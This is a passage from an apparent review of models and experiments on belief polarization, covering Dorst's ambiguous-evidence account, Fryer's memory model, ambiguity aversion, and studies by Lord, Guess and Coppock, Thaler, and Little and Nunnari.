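Some strings look more like words than others, and in Dorst's model Haley should respond to this even though she can't be certain what she is responding to. Her rational credence after failing to find a word therefore depends on whether there is one. It is 2/3 if she has missed a word and 1/3 if there is no word. She doesn't know which of these is rational, and this makes her evidence ambiguous. If she finds a word, she has no such doubt. The rational credence rises from 50% to an average of 83% when there is a word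 and falls only to 33% when there isn't, so it can move towards the truth every time and still go up on average across both cases.

### Ambiguity and the value of evidence

Dorst uses a standard called the value of evidence to decide which updates could be rational. A person values an update if, for any decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by deciding with her later credences as by deciding now. This is equivalent to expecting all her later estimates to be at least as accurate as her present ones. It also means that nobody can offer her one fixed set of bets before the update and another after it that together guarantee her a loss.

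Dorst proves two results for cases with finitely many possibilities. If the evidence is unambiguous, a person values an update exactly when it obeys reflection. If the evidence can be ambiguous, and there is at least one prior with which a person would value the update, then there are infinitely many with which she would value it and still violate reflection. So if rational updates are the ones people should value, a rational person can expect her opinion to move in a particular direction, but only if her evidence can be ambiguous.

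Haley can expect her credence to rise on average without being confident that it will rise. After one search, it is as likely to have fallen as to have risen. To get confident predictions, Dorst repeats the search with many coins. In a typical run of 100 tosses, 50 land heads, and Haley finds 25 words and misses 25. Her credences for the individual coins add up to an estimate of 58 heads. Her credence that more than half of the coins landed heads rises from 46% to about 97%. Thomas looks at strings that have a word only if the coin landed tails, and his credence in the same claim ends below 2%. Haley and Thomas could both have predicted both changes.

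The full value of evidence rules out this longer sequence. If Haley is 90% sure that she will end up at least 90% confident of something, and she values that later opinion, she must already be at least 81% confident of it. Dorst therefore requires only that Haley expect each step to make her more accurate about the question she cares about, which is how the searches went. This allows her to forget the strings. Once she has forgotten a string, she can't reconsider how word-like it looked, so she keeps her credence and stops doubting it. She then has reason to do the next search, although at the outset she would have expected the whole series to mislead her.

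Dorst accepts that some readers will insist on the full standard and reject predictable polarization. He also conjectures that predictable polarization would be impossible if people had to expect greater accuracy about what the rational opinions were, as well as about the searches. His explanation of how people become confidently and predictably opposed therefore depends on the weaker standard, though his conclusion about a single search does not.

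Haley and Thomas have seen different strings, so they have not shared their evidence. Suppose they tell each other which words they found, and each also takes account of the other's failures to find words. Haley's estimate drops from 58.3 heads to 57.5, and Thomas's rises from 41.7 to 42.5. An outsider who knew only which words they had found would estimate 50. The rest of the disagreement comes from impressions of strings that neither can now recall. It would disappear, as in Aumann's theorem, if they knew each other's exact opinions and knew that both had been rational. But people who doubt their own rationality don't know that both have been rational.

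### Headsers and Tailsers

Dorst tested the idea on 250 people recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person considered four coin tosses. "Headsers" did word searches like Haley's, and "Tailsers" did word searches like Thomas's. Two other groups drew marbles from urns instead. For the Headsers among them, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed heads, and two non-black marbles if it had landed tails. A black marble proved heads, and any other colour should have lowered their credence in heads to 1/3. This matches the standard analysis of the word search, but with the urn there is no doubt about the right response.

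| | Headsers' average credence in heads | Tailsers' average credence in heads | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 |
| Urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 |

The gap was clearly larger for word searches than for urns, although the difference between the two groups of Headsers could have been due to chance. As Dorst predicted, people became more accurate mainly when there was a word. Headsers' credence in heads then rose to 67% and Tailsers' fell to 25%, whereas credences barely moved from 50% when there was no word.

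A more direct test of the mechanism failed. If people respond to how word-like a string is, those who miss a word should be more confident that one exists than those who face an impossible string. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% for those who had missed a word and 39% for those with an impossible string, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people who claimed to have found a word were not certain that there was one, so Dorst tried counting only those who reported 100% confidence as having found one. The averages for everyone else were then 52% and 45%, a statistically significant difference, but he chose this definition after seeing the data.

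The results can also be explained more simply if participants underestimate how often they find words. Someone who thinks she would find only one word in ten should be 47% confident that there is a word after failing to find one. If she actually finds half of them, her average credence will be about 61%. Her credences satisfy reflection given her own estimate of her ability, and only an observer who knows her real success rate can predict which way she will move. The urn condition doesn't test this possibility, because participants in it knew the relevant chances. Dorst notes that the experiment shows he could predict the polarization, not that the participants could.

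### Searching for flaws

Dorst argues that looking for a flaw in an argument has the same structure as trying to fill in a word's missing letters. Someone who finds a flaw knows that it counts against the argument. Someone who doesn't may wonder whether the argument is sound or whether she has missed something.

Psychologists have often given people on opposite sides of a dispute the same two studies, one supporting each side. People tend to look harder for flaws in the study they disagree with, and then become more confident in their original view. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that it can be reasonable to spend more effort on a surprising result. The two sides then no longer have the same evidence, since each knows more about the weaknesses of the study it disagrees with. But Kelly thought this justified polarization only for people who didn't realize they were being selective.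 Someone who knows she has looked for flaws in only one study should expect to find them only there, and if she finds none, she should think better of that study.

Dorst replies that failing to find a flaw is ambiguous, so the two effects need not cancel. In one of his examples, a person is 25% confident of a claim and examines a study that supports it. Her credence should fall to 20% if she finds a flaw and to 23% if she misses one, but rise to 27% if there is none. The average is 24.2%, a drop of less than one point. A shift that small would be hard to notice, but many of them could add up.

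Dorst simulated two groups of people who started 50% confident of a claim and repeatedly chose which of two studies to examine for flaws, always picking the one they expected to make them most accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. With 100 simulated people in each group, average confidence ended at 60% in the first group and 39% in the second. In a second simulation, each group saw arguments for only one side and didn't look for flaws, and good arguments were easier to recognize as good than bad ones were to recognize as bad. The groups ended at 65% and 33%. When simulated people examined every argument and found every flaw, their opinions no longer drifted in a predictable direction.

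The simulations assume that failed searches are ambiguous and that people are better at criticizing the other side. Dorst cites experiments that support the second assumption, but they don't show that people's credences after a failed search follow the pattern his model requires.

### Objections to rational ambiguity

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ambiguity disappears once we specify what Haley observes. She has a credence in each combination of there being a word and her finding it, and these credences settle how she should respond to failing to find a word. If word-likeness is an additional clue, she either observes it or doesn't. But in the model, a string is word-like exactly when there is a word, so observing that clue would amount to observing the answer. The reply accepts that people's opinions may drift predictably, because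 nobody can track every combination of possibilities, but it treats the drift as a sign of error.

A numerical example strengthens the objection. Suppose that 2/3 of the strings whose word Haley misses look word-like to her, and so do 1/3 of the strings that have no word. If she can always tell how a string looks to her, she should go to 50% after failing on a string that looks word-like and to 20% after failing on one that doesn't. Averaging these with the 100% she reaches when she finds a word, weighted by how likely each outcome is, gives 50% again. So an imperfect clue leads Haley to violate reflection only if she also can't tell with certainty which clue she received.

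Dorst thinks people are often in that position. Just as a person can be humble without knowing that she is, she can respond correctly to a clue without being sure that she has. He argues that if we insist she can tell two situations apart with certainty whenever she responds to them differently, we are assuming that evidence is never ambiguous. The dispute is therefore partly about how well people can know their own evidence. Lederman's example of Clarisse, who could not always tell what she knew about a rectangle, raised the same question.

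A comment on the LessWrong reply makes the objection in terms of money. Suppose, with the figures from Dorst's model, that a bookmaker pays Haley 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the coin landed heads. After her search, he buys a similar bet on tails at whatever price she then thinks fair, which averages 42 cents. He has paid an average of 92 cents for two bets that together are certain to return a dollar.

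Haley isn't guaranteed to lose in any one round. When there is no word, she charges 67 cents for the second bet, and the bookmaker loses 17 cents. But a bookmaker who could repeat the game many times, always buying at her rational price, would almost certainly make money. This doesn't contradict Dorst's result about the value of evidence, which covers only bets on terms fixed in advance, because the price of the second bet here depends on her later credence.

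### Remembering an interpretation instead of the evidence

Fryer and colleagues explain polarization by a limit on memory. In their model, a person wants to know whether the world is in state A or state B. Some signals clearly favour A and others clearly favour B. The rest are open to interpretation and equally common in both states. The person reads each of these unclear signals as favouring whichever state she currently thinks more likely. She then remembers only her reading, and updates as if it had been a clear signal.

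In their example, two people see the same signals. A clear signal is right two times in three, so it doubles or halves the odds.

| Signal | Credence in A, starting at 75% | Credence in A, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 86% | 40% |
| Unclear | 92% | 25% |
| Unclear | 96% | 14% |
| Favours B | 92% | 8% |
| Favours A | 96% | 14% |
| Unclear | 98% | 8% |
| Favours A | 99% | 14% |

A Bayesian who remembered the signals as they were would ignore the unclear ones, which have a likelihood ratio of 1. The three signals for A and one for B would then raise the two credences to 92% and 57%. The people in the table use their prior twice, once to interpret an unclear signal and again when they update on that interpretation. Pre-screening an expert involves the same kind of double counting.

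The resulting disagreement can be permanent. When clear signals are right two times in three and more than a quarter of all signals are unclear, the two people may become certain of opposite answers. The probability of this approaches 1 as the share of unclear signals approaches 100%. Full Bayesians who saw the same endless sequence would both learn the truth.

Fryer and colleagues nevertheless show that the habit can make sense for someone with a limited memory who has to act on each signal as it arrives. Her current belief is the best guide to what an unclear signal means, so an impatient person does nearly as well as possible by following it. A sufficiently patient person does better by interpreting unclear signals at random at first, despite some mistakes, and relying on her beliefs only after she has learned more. Patience is a matter of what people care about. Values could therefore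 affect these people's beliefs by affecting which shortcut suits them, but two equally impatient people can still end up certain of opposite answers.

To see whether people behave like this, Fryer and colleagues showed 608 online participants six short summaries of research on whether the death penalty deters murder and six on whether human activity causes rising temperatures. Participants reported their opinions before and after reading the summaries, and rated what each one showed. Their ratings leaned towards their existing opinions. Between people at opposite ends of the opinion scale, ratings of the same summary differed by about 0.8 standard deviations.

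That finding fits ordinary Bayesian updating too, since a prior should affect how people read unclear evidence. A more distinctive prediction is that some people will become more extreme after reading evidence that is balanced overall. This happened to 23% of participants on climate change and 31% on the death penalty. The spread of opinions grew for climate change but not detectably for the death penalty. These percentages may overstate the effect, because people don't always give the same answer twice and some would have become more extreme by chance. Fryer and colleagues also point out that a Bayesian with suitable background beliefs could have given any of these answers.

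Contrary to the model, people leaned towards their prior opinions mainly when rating summaries that agreed with them. They showed little such bias when rating opposing summaries, as if they had read the opposing evidence more accurately than the supporting evidence.

People can interpret the same words differently even when they remember them perfectly. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge is "safe for normal use". One listener thinks this includes lorries and another thinks it means only cars. They have heard the same sentence but learned different things about lorries. Halpern and Kets (2015), in *Ambiguous language and common priors*, distinguish the words of a statement from each person's interpretation of them. They show that when interpretations differ, people with a common prior can reach different beliefs after receiving the same information, unless that information is common knowledge.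 The listeners could resolve their disagreement by asking the engineer whether lorries are included.

### When a credence is a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with very little evidence should have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 90%, rather than a single number. When she gets new evidence, she applies Bayes' rule to each probability in the set. In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied a surprising effect of this rule called dilation, in which her credence becomes less precise whatever she learns.

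Suppose Vera's credence that a fair coin has landed heads is exactly 50%. She has almost no idea whether a certain lake is more than 100 metres deep, so her credence in that ranges from 10% to 90%, and she regards the coin and the lake as unrelated. A friend who knows both answers tells her only whether the two claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, her credence in heads must now equal her credence that the lake is more than 100 metres deep. If they don't, it must equal her credence that the lake is not that deep. Both of these range from 10% to 90%, so either answer takes her credence in heads from exactly 50% to that whole range.

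Suppose two people have precise credences of 90% and 10% that the lake is deep. If they heard that the answers matched, their credences in heads would go from 50% to 90% and 10%, respectively. This is ordinary polarization with a background variable, as in the chess example. Vera's set contains both of their opinions, so dilation amounts to the same divergence within one person's range of credences.

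Two people who both start with Vera's credences end with the same range, so they don't disagree about the coin, but they might still act differently. Before the friend spoke, both would have paid 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Afterwards, someone who judges bets by the lowest probability in her range will refuse the bet, while someone who uses the midpoint will accept it.

The cautious person would also prefer not to hear from the friend, because either message would make her turn down a bet she now thinks is good. So she doesn't value the evidence in Dorst's sense. Dorst avoids sets of probabilities for this reason, and argues that models that use them either violate the value of evidence or behave like standard Bayesian models.

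Another approach keeps a single number for a person's degree of belief in each claim but doesn't require the numbers for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. *On attitude polarization under Bayesian learning with non-additive beliefs* derives conditions under which people with such beliefs diverge after seeing the same sample, however large, and in one case even when they start from a common prior. The paper presents this divergence as psychological bias, and its models reduce to rational Bayesian learning when there is no ambiguity.

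### Disliking unknown probabilities

Baliga and colleagues proved that Bayesians who agree on likelihoods cannot polarize in the strict sense, and showed that people who dislike ambiguity can. In their model, a person predicts a quantity that is either 0 or 1, and her penalty is the square of her error. If she predicts 1/2, the penalty is 1/4 either way, so not knowing the probabilities does her no harm. If she predicts 1, the penalty is either 0 or 1. Someone averse to ambiguity hedges by moving her predictions in the direction that makes her expected penalties in the two cases more alike.

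She plans in advance what to predict after each possible signal. Baliga and colleagues assume that she still wants to follow this plan when the signal arrives. But a signal changes how much she has to gain from hedging, so updating by Bayes' rule would often make her want to abandon the plan. In their model, she updates her beliefs so that the planned prediction still seems best to her.

Suppose she is nearly sure that the answer is 0 and then sees a neutral signal, one that is equally likely whichever answer is right. By Bayes' rule, she should not change her credence. Before the signal, she knew that if the answer was 1, she might still learn this from a strong signal and reduce her penalty. That possibility is now gone, so she feels a greater need to hedge by predicting something closer to 1. To keep to her plan, she has to lower her credence in 1 enough to offset that need. Someone nearly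 sure of 1 raises it for the corresponding reason, so the two polarize on a signal that favours neither answer. After the strongest possible signal in either direction, they would both move the same way.

When there are three possible signals and the middle one is neutral, the credence that separates people who go up from people who go down is

1 / (1 + (R × r)^(γ + 1/2))

Here R and r are the likelihood ratios of the highest and lowest signals in favour of 1, and γ measures aversion to ambiguity. With R = 4 and r = 1/2, the dividing line is at 26% for someone with γ = 1 and at 8% for someone with γ = 3. Suppose Clara has γ = 1, Leo has γ = 3, and both are 15% confident that the answer is 1. A neutral signal lowers Clara's credence and raises Leo's.

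Clara and Leo have the same prior, see the same evidence and agree about its likelihoods. They differ only in how much they dislike ambiguity. In this model, that dislike is an attitude to outcomes, separate from a person's credences, and it determines how strongly she wants to even out her expected payoffs. Pozzi, who uses the same framework to study doubt in games, values the framework because it separates people's attitudes to ambiguity from their perception of it. Clara and Leo's disagreement is therefore value-driven, even though neither wants the answer to be 0 or 1.

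People with identical attitudes can polarize in this model too. Someone with Clara's aversion to ambiguity and a credence of 40% would become more confident after the neutral signal, while Clara becomes less confident. Their beliefs depend on an aversion they share, not on a difference in what they want. If neither minded ambiguity, both would follow Bayes' rule and a neutral signal would not change their credences.

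The urn of unknown contents gives some support to the view that aversion to ambiguity is a sensible response to poor information and not a taste, because caution there reflects how little anyone knows. But Clara and Leo have the same information, so its poor quality cannot explain why he is more cautious than she is.

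## What experiments show about why people stay divided

Psychologists were studying people who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence long before economists and philosophers built most of these models. The best-known experiment, published by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, used the question of whether the death penalty deters murder.

### Two classic studies

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty reduced murder and the other finding the opposite. For each study, the student first saw a card giving only the result, then read about the method, other people's criticisms and the researchers' replies. The students used scales from −8 to 8 to rate the studies and to report how far their opinions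 had moved.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing they found the study for deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing they found the study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, after both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty, after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

At first, both sides moved in the same direction. After seeing only the card for deterrence, supporters reported that their belief in it had risen by 1.9 points, and opponents reported a rise of 0.7. After the card against it, supporters reported a fall of 0.9 and opponents a fall of 1.6. The two sides moved in opposite directions only after they had read about the methods and criticisms.

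Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable to judge a study partly by how plausible its result is, as most people do with reports of herbal cures for cancer. But they objected that the students discounted one study because of a belief and then treated the other study as additional support for that belief.

Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, found a similar split over nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read identical descriptions of a real but safely contained breakdown. Afterwards, supporters were more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents were more certain that it was unsafe. Both sides read about only one event, so neither could have chosen a welcome study over an unwelcome one.

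### What a Bayesian might have been thinking

Jern and colleagues worked out how Bayesians could have given the same answers. Their explanation of Plous's result also applies to Ida and Paul. Supporters may expect faults and trust the safeguards, while opponents may see any fault as a sign of danger. They offered two explanations for the death penalty result.

One possible explanation is that people think researchers' expectations affect their results. Suppose that if most experts are right about deterrence, 90% of studies reach the right answer, but if most experts are wrong, a study is equally likely to reach the right or the wrong answer. Conflicting studies are then a sign that most experts are wrong. Take a supporter who is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder and 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. Two conflicting studies raise this person's confidence in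 deterrence from 80% to 88%. The same studies lower the confidence of an opponent with the reverse opinions from 20% to 12%.

This explanation works only if both sides think the experts are against them, and the Stanford students probably thought the opposite. Lord and colleagues had picked students who said in the initial survey that research supported their views. If each side is instead 80% confident that the experts agree with it, the same calculation moves the supporter down from 80% to 69% and the opponent up from 20% to 31%.

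The other explanation resembles the case of the two doctors and the four diseases. Suppose the penalty's deterrent effect could be very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong, and a study finds the true level 70% of the time. A supporter who gives 60% to "very strong" and 20% to "fairly strong" will suspect that a study finding a very weak effect is a fluke. After one study that finds a very weak effect and one that finds a very strong effect, the supporter's credence that the effect is fairly or very strong rises from 80% to 85%. An opponent with the opposite prior goes from 20% to 15%.

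This version needs no assumptions about experts, but it doesn't fit one detail of the results. A Bayesian supporter who read the study against deterrence second should have become less confident after reading it, but the real supporters became slightly more confident. Jern and colleagues note that the original article did not report how much individual answers varied, so it is hard to say whether the increase was due to chance.

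They claim only that the experiment cannot rule out either explanation, not that either is correct. To confirm one, an experimenter would have to measure the relevant background opinions in advance and find that they predicted which way each person's view moved.

There is also some evidence that people in such experiments make an ordinary mistake. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that people often fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Prompting participants to consider such possibilities reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. The prompt should make no difference to an ideal Bayesian, who would already have considered those possibilities.

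### Experiments that supply the prior

Jern and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they asked 417 people online to diagnose a fictitious patient. To give participants a prior, they showed them a chart of how many earlier patients had had each of four diseases, which belonged to two classes. Participants said which class the patient's disease probably belonged to and how certain they were, then saw two conflicting test results and answered again.

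Some participants saw two test results, one naming the most common disease in the likelier class and the other naming the rarest disease in the other class. As with Dr A, this should make a Bayesian more certain. Others saw a pair of results that should make a Bayesian less certain. A control group saw results that named only the two classes, which should not change a Bayesian's certainty. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). The figures below are for participants whom the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be right.

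| | Jern and colleagues | Gelpí and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Became more certain when a Bayesian should | 43% | 45% |
| Became more certain in the control group | 22% | 31% |
| Became less certain when a Bayesian should | 63% | 53% |
| Became less certain in the control group | 39% | 28% |

In both experiments, people's priors affected how they responded to conflicting evidence, in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Nobody had a reason to hope that the patient had one made-up disease rather than another, so wishes cannot explain the pattern. But many participants did not respond as a Bayesian would. When Jern and colleagues left out the question about which test was right, participants most often became less certain after seeing results that should have made them more certain.

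The changes also differed in size. On Gelpí and colleagues' scale from −100 to 100, participants who should have lost certainty ended up an average of 32 points lower than the control group. Those who should have gained certainty ended up only 2 points higher, which could easily be chance. Participants' answers best fitted a model of a person who keeps only two possible diseases in mind at a time. Such a person often compares two diseases that the tests cannot tell apart, and so hardly changes their opinion. Limited attention therefore made people polarize less than ideal Bayesians would have.

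In a second experiment, with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues tried to give participants a reason to want one answer over another. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as a lake turning acidic, and half of them learned that one type of cause would mean a 5% rise in their taxes. This made no significant difference to how they responded to the tests. Among those who faced the tax, the people who felt most affected moved slightly towards the answer that would raise their taxes. But a tax in a made-up story may not make people want an answer strongly, so the result is only weak evidence that such wishes don't matter.

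The economists James Andreoni and Tymofiy Mylovanov showed experimentally in *Diverging Opinions* (2012) that people's views can diverge when they have to form an opinion on one question from information about two. Disagreement also persisted after participants had enough information to agree. They made good use of information they received directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from other people's choices. Aumann's theorem assumes that people trust each other's reasoning, and these participants seem to have trusted it too little.

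Real political opinions are harder to test, because experimenters can't assign people a view of climate science. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), Cook and Lewandowsky told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. In Australia, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming more among supporters of free markets than among opponents. In the United States, it raised people's estimates of the consensus overall, but strong supporters of unregulated markets lowered theirs and became less accepting of human-caused warming.

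Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. In the fitted model, the American reversal came from a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists. Someone who thinks a source is more likely to mislead than to inform, like Rosa in the version with the possible liar, would be expected to respond this way. The model shows that distrust would make the reversal consistent with Bayes' rule, but not where the distrust came from. It might have come from experience, other people's reports or dislike of what climate policy would involve.

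### How often people move in opposite directions

All 48 students in the 1979 experiment read the same mixed evidence, so the researchers could not compare them with similar students who had read something else. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) describes three experiments that add this comparison.

For the death penalty, they updated the original materials and randomly assigned 686 people to read different pairs of studies. Each study supported deterrence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The 118 people who read one study on each side, just as in the original experiment, gave very similar answers to the original participants. Supporters of the death penalty said their belief in deterrence had risen by 2.8 points, and opponents said theirs had fallen by 3.5.

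How much people say their opinions have changed can differ from the measured change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on the death penalty when they asked people how their attitudes had changed, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme views. Researchers can instead measure people's opinions before and after they see the evidence and compare the two. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this has found polarization.

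The random assignment gives a clearer answer. These are average beliefs in deterrence at the end of the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7, worked out from Guess and Coppock's estimates:

| Studies read | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against deterrence | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Two inconclusive | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| One for and one against | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Two for deterrence | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

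Reading the mixed pair raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both groups compared with reading inconclusive studies, though for supporters the difference could be due to chance. Reading two studies for deterrence instead of two against it raised that belief by about one point in both groups. The same comparison raised support for the death penalty less, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, according to the *Errata* to the published article. The smaller effect on support is not surprising, because a person can accept that the penalty deters murder and still think it wrong.

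Guess and Coppock's other experiments concerned gun control and the minimum wage. They ran the first with 2,122 people from a nationally representative panel in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In the second, about 1,170 people watched short videos. Two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage raised opponents' preferred minimum by about 60 cents and proponents' by about $1.40.

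Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects on people who had started out on one side or the other. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. They also describe work by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter on an earlier experiment, in which a factual correction had seemed to strengthen the belief it was meant to correct. Wood and Porter tried 36 versions of the experiment and found this effect in only one. Coppock's book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, is named for the more usual pattern, in which groups with different opinions move in the same direction by similar amounts.

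The average opinion in a group can move one way even when some people move the other way. If 80% of a group moved up by half a point and 20% moved down by half a point, the average would still rise by 0.3 points. Guess and Coppock therefore checked whether opinions became more varied, as they should if people moved in opposite directions. They found no increase in variation for gun control and no reliable increase for the death penalty. Some of the minimum wage videos did make opinions more varied, but this could also happen if everyone moved in the same direction by different amounts.

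In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from moderate to more extreme positions. They distinguished this from cases in which someone with no opinion adopts a moderate one. A researcher who counts both as polarization will overestimate how often evidence divides people who already disagree.

People can move in the same direction without getting closer to agreement. Petra and Felix agreed about every likelihood, yet their odds differed by a factor of 208 at both the start and the end. To close the 2.6-point gap in belief about deterrence, evidence would have to move one group more than the other, and two studies on the same side narrowed it by only 0.4 points. Guess and Coppock's results therefore suggest that most of the division between their participants existed before the experiment began. The results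 do not show whether it came from earlier evidence or from differences in trust, priors or wishes.

### Telling wishes from priors

In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), the political scientist Bullock criticized the common claim that Bayesians must come to agree as they learn, and that voters who don't come to agree must therefore be biased. He argued that disagreement between supporters of different parties is never clear evidence of bias. Most of these voters are not Bayesians, but he found that their reactions to new information were surprisingly close to those Bayes' rule would produce.

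The difficulty also arises when people agree. Two jurors went from 20% to 75% confident of the defendant's guilt on the same evidence, though only one of them wanted a conviction. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) explains that an observer who knows how confident a person was before and after seeing the evidence still cannot tell whether the person updated correctly without knowing what the evidence should have meant to them.

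Researchers call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different processes produce the same observable behaviour. Little and Nunnari trace the problem back at least to Koehler (1993) and cite later discussions by Druckman and McGrath (2019) and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020).

In a study that Jern and colleagues describe, for example, non-coffee drinkers and heavy coffee drinkers read two summaries, one linking coffee to a disease and one finding no link. The non-drinkers became more convinced of the link, while the heavy drinkers did not change their minds. The heavy drinkers may have been unmoved because they wanted coffee to be safe, or because of what they already believed. People who already thought coffee was harmless had more reason to become heavy drinkers, and they would also have had more reason to doubt the study that found a link.

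A wish can also affect a belief indirectly, through a related belief. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models beliefs about related matters, such as the performance of a favoured politician and the bias of newspapers that report on it. Someone who wants the politician to be doing well could decide that a critical newspaper is biased, then discount its reports exactly as a Bayesian with that opinion should. If an experiment measured trust in the newspaper and treated it as a prior, the person's reasoning would appear sound.

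Some experiments give people evidence whose correct meaning the experimenter knows, such as a signal that is right two times in three. The results are mixed. Thaler lists three papers in which people responded more strongly to good news than to bad, and five that found no such difference. People in these experiments also tend to respond too weakly to good and bad news alike, which makes it hard to detect a modest effect of their wishes.

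In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested whether people who reason more carefully are more biased. Some theories of motivated reasoning predict this because such people are better at defending what they want to believe. The study compared people's beliefs with what an unbiased Bayesian would have concluded, and people who did better on a test of analytic thinking were closer to this standard. They did not seem to use careful thinking to serve their political wishes, although this does not show that they had none.

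### A message with nothing to learn from

Thaler's experiment avoids the problem by removing the evidence. In one question, participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to give the rate in 2016. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low.

Suppose the experimenter simply told everyone that the rate had risen, and that the message was equally likely to come from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. A Republican who was already 70% confident that the rate had risen should rate the message 70% likely to be true, and a Democrat who was 30% confident should rate it 30% likely. Their ratings would differ by 40 percentage points even if their wishes had no effect on their judgment.

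Thaler's message therefore compared the answer with each person's median, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. This makes the likelihood ratio 1, so neither a Bayesian nor someone who just gives their prior too much weight should trust one message more than the other.

The 897 participants had passed checks on attention and comprehension and liked one party more than the other. They gave about 9 points more credence to messages that suited their party than to messages that didn't, and this preference appeared on eight of the nine political topics. Messages that suited their party got about 4 points more credence than messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and messages that didn't got about 5 points less. The preference was larger among strong partisans. A replication a year later with new participants confirmed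 the main results.

The messages also changed people's answers to the original questions. When Thaler let half the participants guess again, they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them towards it. Opinions therefore moved further apart, although nobody had learned anything. On political topics, people trusted the lying source 6 points more than the truthful one. If wishful thinking has already pushed someone's guess too high, a true message will say that the answer is below their guess, which they don't want to hear.

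The test depends on people reporting their medians accurately. If they actually thought there was a 55% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess, ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the whole 9-point difference. This might happen if their first guesses were hasty and further thought brought them closer to their party's view. Thaler found no sign that people spent longer thinking about welcome messages (14.6 seconds) than unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). The result also held among people whose guesses were exactly midway between the upper and lower bounds they gave, which suggests that lopsided beliefs were not the cause.

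Another objection is that some people may have answered to show support for their party, whatever they believed. But they could already have done that in their first guess, so this would not explain why their second guesses moved in their party's favour. A further objection is that some people may have assumed the "Fake News" source was biased against their party. If so, they should have followed a welcome message more closely than an unwelcome one they rated equally likely to be true, but Thaler found no clear sign of this.

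The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's wishes affect their credences. The effect is like that of an additional piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. This is small compared with many differences in priors, but it could add up. If wishes had the same effect with each of ten messages about one question, two people who began at 50% and wanted opposite answers would end at about 86% and 14%. Participants received only one message on each question, so whether the effect accumulates is unknown.

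### Assigning the motive

Thaler inferred people's motives from their party. Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a successful test has to change people's motives experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Little and Nunnari try to do this in two experiments with ordinary political information. The experiments rely on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same final credence whatever order the information arrives in.

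Participants in the first experiment read about real ballot propositions. For each one, they saw reasons for or against it and which politicians supported it, with the party balance of those politicians chosen at random. Some participants saw the endorsements first and others saw the reasons first. If people want their party to be right, an early endorsement should affect how they read the reasons, and so have more influence than a late one.

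An endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice as much influence as a reason in favour, and people were more persuaded by reasons that matched their existing opinion. We would expect both findings if people sincerely think that their party supports better policies, although the findings are often taken as signs of bias. The order of the information made no detectable difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts.

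In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some people learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. People assigned to argue in favour were more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it. The difference was about 7% among those who learned their side after reading and almost 12% among those who learned it before.

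The assignment was random, so the two sides' earlier evidence and priors cannot explain this difference. The order effect also suggests that knowing their side changes how people take in information, not only what they say at the end. Little and Nunnari asked some participants for their opinions after each piece of information, and about half of the order effect seemed to develop during the reading. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and in their planned memory test, participants showed no significant tendency to remember the more useful facts.

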